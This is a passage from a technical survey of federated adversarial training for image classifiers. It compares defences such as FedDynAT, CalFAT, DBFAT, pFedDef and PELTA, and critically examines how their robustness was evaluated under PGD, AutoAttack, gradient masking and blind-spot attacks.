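FedDynAT also replaces plain federated averaging with a method called FedCurv, which adds a penalty to each client's loss:

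$$R_k(w) = \sum_{j \neq k} (w - w_j)^T\, \mathrm{diag}(I_j)\,(w - w_j)$$

Here $w_j$ are the weights that client $j$ uploaded in the previous round. $I_j$, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly client $j$'s predictions depend on each weight. Each client can change weights that matter little to the other clients, but is penalized for changing weights that matter more to them.

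The table compares FedDynAT with adversarial training at one pass per round, again with non-IID data.

| Data and network | Clients | FedDynAT | One pass per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 5 | 66.8% / 35.9% in 100 rounds | 67.5% / 36.0% in 800 |
| | 10 | 62.6% / 33.3% in 100 | 52.7% / 31.2% in 1,400, not converged |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 5 | 69.1% / 35.6% in 50 | 69.0% / 35.7% in 300 |
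| | 10 | 65.0% / 32.7% in 50 | 57.6% / 33.9% in 900, not converged |
| EMNIST | 5 | 83.5% / 58.0% in 50 | 83.5% / 58.0% in 150 |
| | 10 | 82.5% / 56.5% in 100 | 82.5% / 56.5% in 250 |

FedDynAT needed 60% to 88% fewer rounds where both methods converged, but it did not recover the robustness lost to non-IID data. With five clients, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 36%, compared with 42% or more for pooled training.

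Most of the saving comes from the schedule. With five clients and 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, the schedule with plain averaging reached 66.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy, and the latter was less than a point below FedDynAT's. FedCurv helped more with two or ten clients, adding two to three points.

The schedule's advantage over a fixed number of passes is less certain. When Shah and colleagues allowed 100 rounds with five clients, the best fixed setting reached 64.9% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy. The schedule with plain averaging improved only on the clean accuracy. At 50 rounds, the schedule led by seven points in robust accuracy, but they chose the best fixed setting by its clean accuracy, and another setting might have been more robust.

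Counting rounds also understates FedCurv's communication. Each client uploads $I_j$ as well as its weights, which doubles the upload. The server must also send each client information about the other clients, along with the global model. Expanding the square in the penalty reduces this information to two sums, $\sum_j I_j$ and $\sum_j I_j w_j$, but each is as long as the model itself. Each round therefore transfers five model-sized lists of numbers per client instead of two.

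### The cost of a whole training run

A model with 10 million weights at 4 bytes each takes up 40 MB, so a client that downloads and uploads it once transfers 80 MB per round. This comes to 24 GB over 300 rounds and 64 GB over 800 rounds.

The extra rounds multiply the computation too. With PGD-10 on every example, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, each pass over the data takes 11 times the work of an ordinary one. With one pass per round in both cases, the whole run takes

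$$11 \times \frac{800}{300} \approx 29$$

times as much computation as ordinary training. The table adds the FedDynAT schedule, which involves about 570 passes over 100 rounds, assuming that the 100-round results used the settings given above.

| Training | Rounds | Passes over local data | Data moved per client | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 300 | 24 GB | 1 |
| Adversarial, one pass per round | 800 | 800 | 64 GB | 29 |
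| Adversarial, falling schedule, plain averaging | 100 | about 570 | 8 GB | 21 |
| FedDynAT | 100 | about 570 | 20 GB | 21, plus the work for $I_j$ |

The last two rows show that a federation can avoid most of the extra traffic much more easily than the extra computation. They do not show that adversarial training needs less communication than ordinary training, because ordinary training could also save rounds by using more local passes.

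These totals apply to a client that takes part in every round, such as a hospital, for which 64 GB over a whole training run is trivial. Uploading the client's half of that data at 1 MB/s, the most that McMahan and colleagues expected of a phone, would take about nine hours. Computation would be a greater burden for a slow device. A phone that needed two minutes for an ordinary round would spend 10 hours on 300 rounds of ordinary training, but more than 12 days on 800 rounds of adversarial training. A real cross-device system would spread this work over many phones.

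Starting from a pretrained model can reduce traffic much further. In *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* (2026), clients share only a short list of numbers that adjusts a pretrained network, which cuts traffic per round by a factor of about 545. On heavily skewed CIFAR-10 data, the method reached 94.07% clean accuracy, against 93.79% for federated averaging of all the weights. The study attributes this to lower drift, since clients can move the model in only a few directions. With a traffic budget of 200 MB per client, the method could run about 150 rounds, while averaging all the weights could run only one.

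At that rate, the 64 GB in the example would shrink to about 120 MB. But these results are for ordinary training, and a few directions may not be enough to make a model robust. Qi and colleagues' adapters are better evidence that small uploads can work with adversarial training.

### Slack Federated Adversarial Training

FedDynAT limits drift by changing what clients do. Slack Federated Adversarial Training, by Zhu and colleagues, instead changes how the server averages the results. It addresses a drop in robust accuracy, to well below that of pooled training, which they observed late in training on non-IID data.

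1. Each client trains adversarially and uploads its weights together with its average adversarial loss $L_k$.
2. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data, $n_k/n$, and ranks the clients by the result.
3. It gives the $\hat K$ clients with the lowest values a factor $P_k = (1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ and all others a factor of 1.
4. It averages the weights with these factors:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_k P_k\, n_k\, w_{t+1}^k}{\sum_k P_k\, n_k}$$

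The constant $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary averaging. Zhu and colleagues treat a high adversarial loss as a sign that a client's attacks have pulled its model in an unusual direction. Giving such clients less influence should keep the average closer to what the clients have in common. The server then minimises a lower bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself, which puts less emphasis on the worst cases.

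The change in weights is small. With $\alpha = 1/11$, the factor is 1.2. If 25 clients have equal data and the server favours five of them, the five receive 23% of the weight instead of 20%. On non-IID CIFAR-10, this reweighting raised clean accuracy from 59.0% to 62.7% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 33.0% to 35.8%. With 10, 20 and 50 clients, the gain under PGD-20 was between 1.4 and 3.0 points.

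Zhu and colleagues also tested the method with AutoAttack and combined it with two general remedies for drift. FedProx adds a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$ for moving a client's weights $w$ away from the weights $w_t$ the server sent. Scaffold corrects each client's steps for the difference between its gradients and the average. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack.

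| Averaging method | CIFAR-10, without / with slack | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 29.2% / 31.7% | 12.2% / 12.5% | 66.6% / 68.9% |
| FedProx | 30.1% / 31.8% | 12.0% / 12.4% | 65.8% / 68.8% |
| Scaffold | 31.0% / 33.3% | 15.3% / 15.8% | 67.2% / 68.4% |

The reweighting helped in every case, though the gains on CIFAR-100 were at most half a point. Scaffold alone helped more on CIFAR-100 than the reweighting. Zhang and colleagues found less benefit from general remedies such as FedProx and Scaffold. With PGD training on non-IID CIFAR-10, average accuracy under four attacks was 26.8% for federated averaging, 27.5% for FedProx and 27.2% for Scaffold. Xiong and colleagues also use the FedProx penalty in their 2026 defence, where clients train on a mixture of clean and PGD examples.

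Two further tests support Zhu and colleagues' explanation. Favouring the clients with the highest losses gave lower robustness than ordinary averaging, and favouring low-loss clients in training without adversarial examples lowered accuracy. Their convergence analysis for federated learning is less conclusive, because it allows the method to be faster or slower than ordinary averaging, depending on the data.

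A high loss can also mean that a client's data are rare or difficult. In a federation of hospitals that mostly treat adults, a children's hospital might have a high loss in every round. The server would then repeatedly reduce the influence of the only client whose data could train the model on children's scans. Zhu and colleagues found that the most favoured client changed during training, but some client may still never have been favoured. They measured accuracy on a common test set, so gains for other clients could hide a drop in accuracy for one.

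Some federations do the reverse and give more weight to clients with high losses, so that the model works acceptably for everyone. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this goal conflicts with robustness when data are non-IID. The server also ranks clients by their loss multiplied by their share of the data, so a client with little data can be among the favoured ones even if its loss per example is high.

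### CalFAT: correcting for label skew

In the example of the blurred photograph, the clients' models disagree because each has to learn how common cats and dogs are in its own data. Chen and colleagues' method, CalFAT, supplies these frequencies during training so that the network does not have to learn them. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $\pi_k^c$ is the share of that class in client $k$'s data, the loss for an example with label $y$ is

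$$-\log \frac{\pi_k^{y}\, e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_c \pi_k^{c}\, e^{f_c(x)}}$$

Adding a tiny constant to each share avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The client with 90% cats and the client with 90% dogs can both give the blurred photograph equal scores for cat and dog, and the shares convert these scores into the right probabilities for each client. CalFAT generates its PGD examples with a similarly corrected loss. It needs no extra communication because each client uses only its own class counts.

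Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data the client models become the same if images of each class look alike on all clients. Hospitals with different scanners would not meet this condition.

They tested the method with five clients over 150 rounds, with one local pass per round and heavily skewed CIFAR-10 data.

| Clients' data | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
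| IID | PGD training | 75.9% | 42.2% | |
| IID | CalFAT | 74.2% | 44.7% | |
| Skewed | PGD training | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| Skewed | CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |

Label skew lowered PGD training's accuracy under PGD-20 by 15 points, far more than in Shah and colleagues' experiments. CalFAT recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy and gained about 4 points under PGD-20, but only 0.4 points under AutoAttack. On the other three datasets, CalFAT also beat the best competing method by 10 to 26 points in clean accuracy but by less than one point under AutoAttack.

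Even that small lead is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues report two different AutoAttack accuracies for CalFAT on a more skewed version of CIFAR-10. One table gives 25.7% and another gives 20.4%, although the clean and PGD-20 accuracies are the same in both. CalFAT is therefore a good way to improve low clean accuracy, but there is little evidence that it makes models more robust to strong attacks.

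All the methods did worse with more clients. With 100 clients, CalFAT had 40.7% clean accuracy and 12.5% under AutoAttack, while PGD training had 23.9% and 10.8%. Each client also had less data, because the same images were divided among more clients.

### DBFAT: using the global model as a guide

Zhang and colleagues' method, DBFAT, adds two terms to local training. One gives more weight to images near the model's decision boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the answer. If PGD needs $d_i$ steps to fool the model on image $i$, the image's weight is

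$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where the sum runs over the batch. The other term penalises a client when its model's output on an adversarial image differs from the global model's output on the clean image. Clients already have the global model at the start of each round, so this requires no extra communication. It keeps their models close in what they predict, whereas FedProx keeps them close in their weights.

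In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 58.8% / 22.1% | 15.3% / 8.6% |
| TRADES | 68.6% / 20.9% | 46.3% / 17.9% |
| AVMixup | 70.3% / 22.3% | 48.2% / 19.4% |
| DBFAT | 72.2% / 24.3% | 52.2% / 21.2% |

DBFAT was the best method in both settings, but it led AVMixup, which trains on blends of clean and adversarial images, by about two points under AutoAttack. Its much larger lead over PGD training on non-IID data may be misleading, because PGD training had 15.3% clean accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 in this comparison but 46.8% in another comparison in the same paper.

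The weighting of images also seems too weak to matter much. In a batch of 32, the formula gives an average weight of 0.97, and an image that takes twice the average number of steps still gets 0.94. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that removing the weighting lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and average robust accuracy by 1.9, more than removing the global model's guidance did. Either their code weights images more strongly than the published formula does, or part of the difference is random variation between runs.

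### Sharing some of the data

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) reduced the skew itself by giving every client some images from a shared pool with equal numbers from each class. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds, with five clients that each had two classes of their own.

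| Share of the pool given to each client | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| 40% | 70.1% | 54.8% |
| 90% | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| 100% | 73.8% | 56.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 10%. This fits the explanation of drift, since a client's model is less likely to forget a class if it trains on even a few examples of it. Sharing helped even more when each client had only one class. In an experiment with ten such clients, it raised clean accuracy from 11%, about the level of guessing, to 67%.

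The robust accuracies are much less reliable. Dang and colleagues added random noise to the attacked images before classifying them, which can disrupt an attacker's carefully calculated changes, but an attacker who knew about the noise could allow for it. With ten IID clients, Dang and colleagues report 66% accuracy on clean images and 77% under PGD, although a proper attack cannot raise accuracy.

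Dang and colleagues also claim to outperform CalFAT under the same conditions, with 68.5% clean accuracy against 64.7%. But the CalFAT figure comes from a small network. Chen and colleagues reported 76.7% for CalFAT with a ResNet-18, without sharing any data. In the same comparison, Dang and colleagues give their method's accuracy under FGSM as 50.2% in the text and 54.7% in the table.

The approach predates the 2025 paper. In *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023) reported that sharing raised clean accuracy from 57.8% to 85.0% when clients had two classes each. That is well above the 66.2% they obtained with IID clients, which is surprising even though sharing roughly doubled each client's training images.

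Sharing real training data also undermines the reason for using federated learning. Hospitals that are not allowed to exchange scans cannot pool even some of them, so they would need a suitable public dataset. If one exists, even a small one might improve clean accuracy more than changing the loss or the averaging, but these experiments do not show how much it would improve robustness.

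## Missed attacks of the kind used in training

An adversarially trained model still misclassifies many images altered in exactly the way it trained against. In Tang and colleagues' FedProphet experiments, VGG16 with end-to-end adversarial training reached 79.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 55.0% under AutoAttack. The model classified about a quarter of the test images correctly until an attacker changed their pixels by at most 8/255.

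PGD-20, a longer run of the attack used in training, accounted for 23 of those 25 percentage points, and the stronger attacks in AutoAttack added the other two. Most of the failures therefore happen on images where ordinary PGD succeeds, either because training never made the model fully robust or because its robustness did not extend to new images. The rest come from adversarial examples that PGD does not find.

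### Why PGD overlooks adversarial examples

The min-max objective is defined using the worst alteration in the perturbation set. PGD may not find it, because it increases the loss from only one starting point for a fixed number of steps and may end at a lower local maximum or stop before reaching any. During training, a client then learns from a weaker example than the worst one. During testing, a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, so robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

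Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss function. Extra steps help little, because the loss usually levels off after a few of them. The trouble with the usual loss shows in its gradient. If $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability, then

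$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the model gives the right class $y$ a probability $p_y$ close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0. Every term in the gradient is then so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant pushes the highest probability close to 1 without changing the predicted class. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

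Croce and Hein's new loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change it. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. It halves the step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, then resumes from the best point so far. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under the most successful fixed-step PGD was 54.8% with the usual loss and 50.5% with the new one. Under Auto-PGD with the new loss, it was 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

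AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses, FAB, which searches for the nearest misclassified point, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all four attacks. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, since it can also miss adversarial examples.

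### Federated models under stronger tests

Tang and colleagues tested all their models with both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. The figures below are for the balanced mix of devices. FedRolex gives weak clients thinner networks, and FedRBN gives them statistics from clients that train adversarially. In FedDF, clients train networks of different sizes and the server trains one network to imitate their outputs.

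| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 / AutoAttack | Caltech-256, PGD-20 / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | 56.76% / 55.01% | 19.76% / 18.36% |
| FedRolex | 54.13% / 53.51% | 11.78% / 9.84% |
| FedRBN | 42.88% / 39.82% | 3.14% / 0% |
| FedDF | 24.88% / 18.72% | 4.83% / 4.10% |

Under AutoAttack, end-to-end training lost less than two points on either dataset, so its PGD results were nearly right. FedRBN had no robustness on Caltech-256, and FedDF lost a quarter of its apparent robustness on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack also removed most of CalFAT's lead over plain PGD training in the label-skew experiments described earlier.

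Zizzo and colleagues' handwriting models lost robust accuracy when attacked with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, where the attacker needs only one restart to succeed. The reported fall of 10 to 20% would take their best federated model from 33.7% to between 27% and 30% if it is relative, or to between 14% and 24% if it is in percentage points. The fall was bigger than they expected, and they had not found its cause. Federation alone cannot explain it, because the model trained on pooled data lost accuracy too.

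### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. The attacks in the paper broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. PGD training was not among the seven. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy under the attacks, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that its robustness did not come from masking.

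Athalye and colleagues also list signs that masking is likely: black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or the model keeps some accuracy however much the attacker may change the input. Catastrophic overfitting is a narrower case in which misleading gradients make FGSM fail but PGD still succeeds.

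In a federation, a malicious client can deliberately introduce masking. Zizzo and colleagues demonstrated this against Krum, an aggregation rule that selects the single client update closest to its neighbours.

1. The attacker trains a copy of the global model with its scores divided by 100 before they become probabilities, and uses it to relabel the local data with those probabilities.
2. The attacker trains a second copy on these labels, again with the division. The network learns to produce very large scores to compensate.
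3. Without the division, the large scores make the finished model almost certain of its answers, so its gradients vanish.
4. The attacker changes only the layer with the fewest weights, which keeps the update close enough to the honest ones for Krum to choose it.

With 24 malicious clients out of 51, the MNIST model had 81.99% accuracy under ordinary PGD, almost the same as the 81.82% it had without an attacker. When Zizzo and colleagues rescaled the scores before computing gradients, accuracy fell to 0.29%. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 67.41% to 4.19%. Black-box attacks also lowered accuracy more than PGD did on both datasets, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign. The malicious clients' attack failed against two other aggregation rules, which average many updates and so blur the attack's precise changes. Clean MNIST accuracy dropped from 97.4% to 88.4%, which might reveal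 the attack, but a server that checked only PGD accuracy would not have detected it.

### Blind spots between training examples

Even with a perfect inner maximisation, adversarial training would only protect images near the training images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* that robustness fades for images far from all the training images. They measured each test image's distance from its five nearest training images, using the features inside a network instead of raw pixels, and attacked adversarially trained models. On all three datasets, attacks succeeded more often on the more distant images.

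They also compared whole datasets by estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions, which measures how much the two differ and is zero when they are identical. Attack success covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | Allowed change per pixel | Divergence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 6.4% | 86.1% |
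| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 37.9% | 87.0% |

Attack success rises with the divergence across the three datasets, but three is a small sample, and the bound on the attacker's changes was three times as large on MNIST as on Fashion-MNIST. By another of Zhang and colleagues' measures, average distance to the training images, MNIST's test set is closer to its training set than Fashion-MNIST's is. The trend within each dataset is better evidence because the model and the bound stay the same.

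The blind-spot attack by Zhang and colleagues moves an image away from the training data before attacking it. With pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, it replaces each value $x$ with $\alpha x + \beta$, which lowers the contrast and can add a grey background. The digits remain easy to read, and the model still classifies them correctly. An ordinary attack then starts from the new image. Because a given change is relatively larger in a fainter image, they also report results with the limit on the size of the change multiplied by $\alpha$.

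| MNIST images | Clean accuracy | Success within 0.3 | Success within 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| α = 0.9, β = 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| α = 0.8, β = 0 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| α = 0.7, β = 0 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| α = 0.7, β = 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The smaller bound removes most of the effect of a slight loss of contrast, but almost none of the effect of the largest shift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack goes beyond the usual perturbation set, because it changes the contrast in addition to making the permitted alteration. It is still a fair test of whether robustness extends to other valid pictures of the same digits.

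The evidence that the attack works is stronger than the evidence that distance from the training data explains it. Zhang and colleagues found that making images fainter barely changed their measured distance from the training data but made nearly all of them vulnerable. They conclude that a defender could not detect blind spots by measuring this distance. The result could equally mean that their measure misses whatever makes these images vulnerable.

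None of these experiments used federated clients, so the following points about small client datasets are inferences. A clinic with 500 scans has large gaps between its training examples, and adversarial training on those scans alone would probably protect few new ones. Federation should help because other clients' data fill some of the gaps, but gaps would remain where no client has much data. A hospital whose scanner produces fainter images than every other client's might get accurate results from the shared model but little protection. Zizzo and colleagues found that robustness varied between clients, and that clients with lower clean accuracy tended to have lower robust accuracy.

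Zhang and colleagues also cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, even when the data come from two simple bell-shaped distributions. The proof gives some support to Li and colleagues' complaint about massive data.

### Attacks from other clients

In experiments without any defence, Kim and colleagues found that one client could use its own copy of the model to craft attacks that cut the other clients' accuracy to zero. Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiments with adversarial training, using PGD-10 on half of each client's data. The table lists clean accuracy, accuracy under attack by another client, and accuracy under attack by an outsider, in that order. The last row is their method, pFedDef, in which clients have different models.

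| Training | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity photographs | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated adversarial training | 80% / 30% / 77% | 78% / 18% / 69% | 61% / 0% / 61% |
| Adversarial training by each client alone | 30% / 28% / 28% | 58% / 35% / 37% | 79% / 48% / 40% |
| pFedDef | 66% / 48% / 62% | 78% / 35% / 61% | 79% / 52% / 53% |

On CIFAR-10, federated adversarial training made attacks from outside the federation almost ineffective but gave much less protection against other clients, who hold the exact weights of the model they attack. The outside attacks were fairly weak, though, because Kim and colleagues built them on a separately trained model without adversarial training. An attacker who expected a robust target could train a robust substitute, so the true gap between insiders and outsiders may be smaller.

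Xiong and colleagues studied clients whose models differ slightly after local training. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients and 400 rounds of training. An attacker used its local model to craft adversarial examples with one of four iterative attacks, each with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Without a defence, accuracy under attack was below 1% in every case, for both IID and non-IID data.

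This limits the practical relevance of their theory, which links successful transfer to similar data. They did find that attacks transferred less well the more clients' models or class mixes differed. The rank correlation between the difference in class mix and the difference in loss was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. But the differences that arose in these non-IID federations were far too small to protect any client.

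Their defence adds a filter to adversarial training. The filter treats an image as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition, $x = U\Sigma V^T$, to split it into simple patterns whose strengths are the entries of $\Sigma$. A trainable mask $M$ rescales these strengths, giving $U(\Sigma \odot M)V^T$, so the model can learn to weaken patterns that attacks exploit. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under the most damaging of the four attacks.

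| Data and network | Federated adversarial training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID, VGG11 | 93.5% / 78.0% | 92.6% / 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, IID, WRN28 | 86.0% / 78.2% | 86.4% / 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, VGG11 | 86.1% / 45.1% | 83.6% / 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, WRN28 | 74.5% / 45.7% | 77.5% / 54.1% |
| SVHN, IID, VGG11 | 95.7% / 42.9% | 95.7% / 45.6% |
| SVHN, IID, WRN28 | 95.7% / 54.9% | 95.5% / 56.5% |
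| SVHN, non-IID, VGG11 | 93.6% / 27.4% | 94.1% / 28.5% |
| SVHN, non-IID, WRN28 | 90.8% / 23.2% | 92.0% / 25.0% |

The filter added between 1.1 and 8.4 points, while non-IID data lowered accuracy under attack by about 30 points on CIFAR-10. Training on different data made the clients' models less robust, which far outweighed any protection the clients gained from having different models.

The CIFAR-10 figures for IID data are suspiciously high. Xiong and colleagues report that a VGG11 trained on pooled data kept 93% or more accuracy under all four attacks, while Tang and colleagues' end-to-end model kept only 55% under AutoAttack with the same bound. With IID data an attacker's model should be almost identical to the victim's, so the attacks should be nearly white-box, but they may have been weaker than intended. Gradient masking is another possible explanation, since gradients through a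 singular value decomposition can be numerically unstable. Xiong and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which could have helped to show whether the model was as robust as the figures suggest.

### Giving each client a different model

Kim and colleagues' pFedDef makes it harder for clients to attack one another by personalising their models. It assumes that each client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions, three in the experiments. The federation trains one network $h_m$ for each distribution, and client $c$ combines their predictions with its own weights:

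$$h_c = \sum_{m} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m$$

Every client receives the three networks, but an attacker does not know the victim's weights $\pi_{c,m}$. Each client regularly uses its current model to make new adversarial examples and adds them to its training data. Clients with spare computing power make more of these examples to compensate for similar clients that cannot.

On CIFAR-10, pFedDef raised accuracy under attack by another client from 30% to 48%, but lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 66%. On the celebrity photographs, it nearly doubled accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy. On fake news, it was hardly better than having each client train alone. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 7% to 16%.

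Client drift makes an averaged model worse, but it helps against attacks that transfer from one client to another. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between two clients' decision boundaries in the direction of an attack. The average rose from 4.5 with personalisation alone to 32.7 when they added adversarial training, so an alteration that crossed one client's boundary was less likely to cross another's.

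A simpler way to make models differ is to have clients train the finished shared model a little further on their own data. This made federated adversarial training about as robust against other clients as pFedDef, although too much local training reduced clean accuracy. It may be the better option for weak devices, because pFedDef trains and sends three networks instead of one. But pFedDef gained little from making more than 30% of the data adversarial or taking more than five PGD steps, which limits the computation needed for the attack steps.

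An attacker could also try to fool all three networks at once. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this by averaging the alterations produced by up to three cooperating clients. pFedDef resisted it well, but averaging finished alterations is a fairly weak method. A single client has all three networks, so it could run PGD on their combined loss for many weightings. Until someone tests that attack, the 48% is best read as accuracy against clients who do not adapt to the defence.

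### Hiding gradients in trusted hardware

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, propose to keep part of the model out of the attacker's reach. Many processors have a protected area, such as Arm's TrustZone, whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Their system, PELTA, runs the first layers of the network there. If $u$ is the output of these layers, the gradient that PGD needs is

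$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^T \nabla_u L$$

The attacker can still compute $\nabla_u L$ from the exposed layers but lacks the other factor. Hiding only the first layers is enough. This matters because TrustZone may offer only 30 MB of memory, while large models can exceed 500 MB. For the vision transformer ViT-L/16, PELTA hides 1.3% of the model and needs about 15 MB.

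Queyrut and colleagues tested models that had not been adversarially trained on 1,000 images that each model classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the shield raised ViT-L/16's accuracy from 1.2% to 99.2% under PGD and from 0% to 90.6% under Auto-PGD. The accuracy of ResNet-56, a convolutional network, rose from 0% to only 57.1% under Auto-PGD.

These results depend on a weak attacker, who replaced the missing factor with a randomly initialised operation that only enlarges $\nabla_u L$ to the size of the image. Even so, Auto-PGD fooled ResNet-56 on 43% of the images. Athalye and colleagues had already shown a stronger attack on defences that block gradients, which uses the real layer in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients in the backward pass. Queyrut and colleagues recognise this danger, but argue that an attacker would have limited time and would find it harder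 to train a good approximation the more of the model is hidden.

So little of the model is hidden that the hidden part may not be hard to copy. In the vision transformers, it essentially multiplies pieces of the image by a matrix and adds constants. The exposed layers take the result as input, so an attacker who can read that result could probably work out the matrix by feeding in enough test images. If the federation started from a public pretrained model, the attacker might already have a close copy of the first layers.

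Queyrut and colleagues assume that nobody can extract secrets from the hardware's protected area through side channels, such as timing or power use, and they did not measure how much PELTA slows down training. They also state that PELTA does not defend against black-box attacks. A client can label its own images with the finished model, train a substitute on them, and attack the substitute, whose gradients it can all see.

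## Other kinds of altered input

Researchers use a limit of 8/255 per pixel value for convenience, but real attackers don't have to keep to it. They can also rotate a picture, shift its colours or cover a small part of it. Avent and colleagues warned that adversarial training typically helps only against the type of alteration used in training. Experiments on pooled data largely support this and give an idea of the drawbacks of wider protection.

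### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.3, −0.4 and 0. Researchers commonly measure the size of such a change $\delta$ in three ways:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, here 0.4.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, here 0.5.
- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$, here 0.7.

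On a whole image, the three measures can differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each of three colours in each of its 32 × 32 pixels. For such images, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) set limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

| Change to the image | $\ell_\infty$ (limit 0.03) | $\ell_2$ (limit 0.5) | $\ell_1$ (limit 12) |
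|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92.2 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 2 × 2 patch from black to white | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Faint noise over the whole image satisfies only the $\ell_\infty$ limit, and the small patch satisfies only the $\ell_1$ limit. Many other alterations, such as a larger patch, exceed all three limits. Rotating a picture by a few degrees moves nearly every pixel, so values along a black-and-white edge can change from black to white even though a person barely notices the rotation. A slight change of colour can shift thousands of values by more than 0.03.

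### When robustness to one change rules out another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some data no model can resist two kinds of alteration at once. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$, and $d$ weak features, which are normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small and proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

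With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them averages $200y$ with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ = 0.04 can move the average sum from $200y$ to $-200y$ but cannot flip $x_0$. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ but can change the sum by at most 2.

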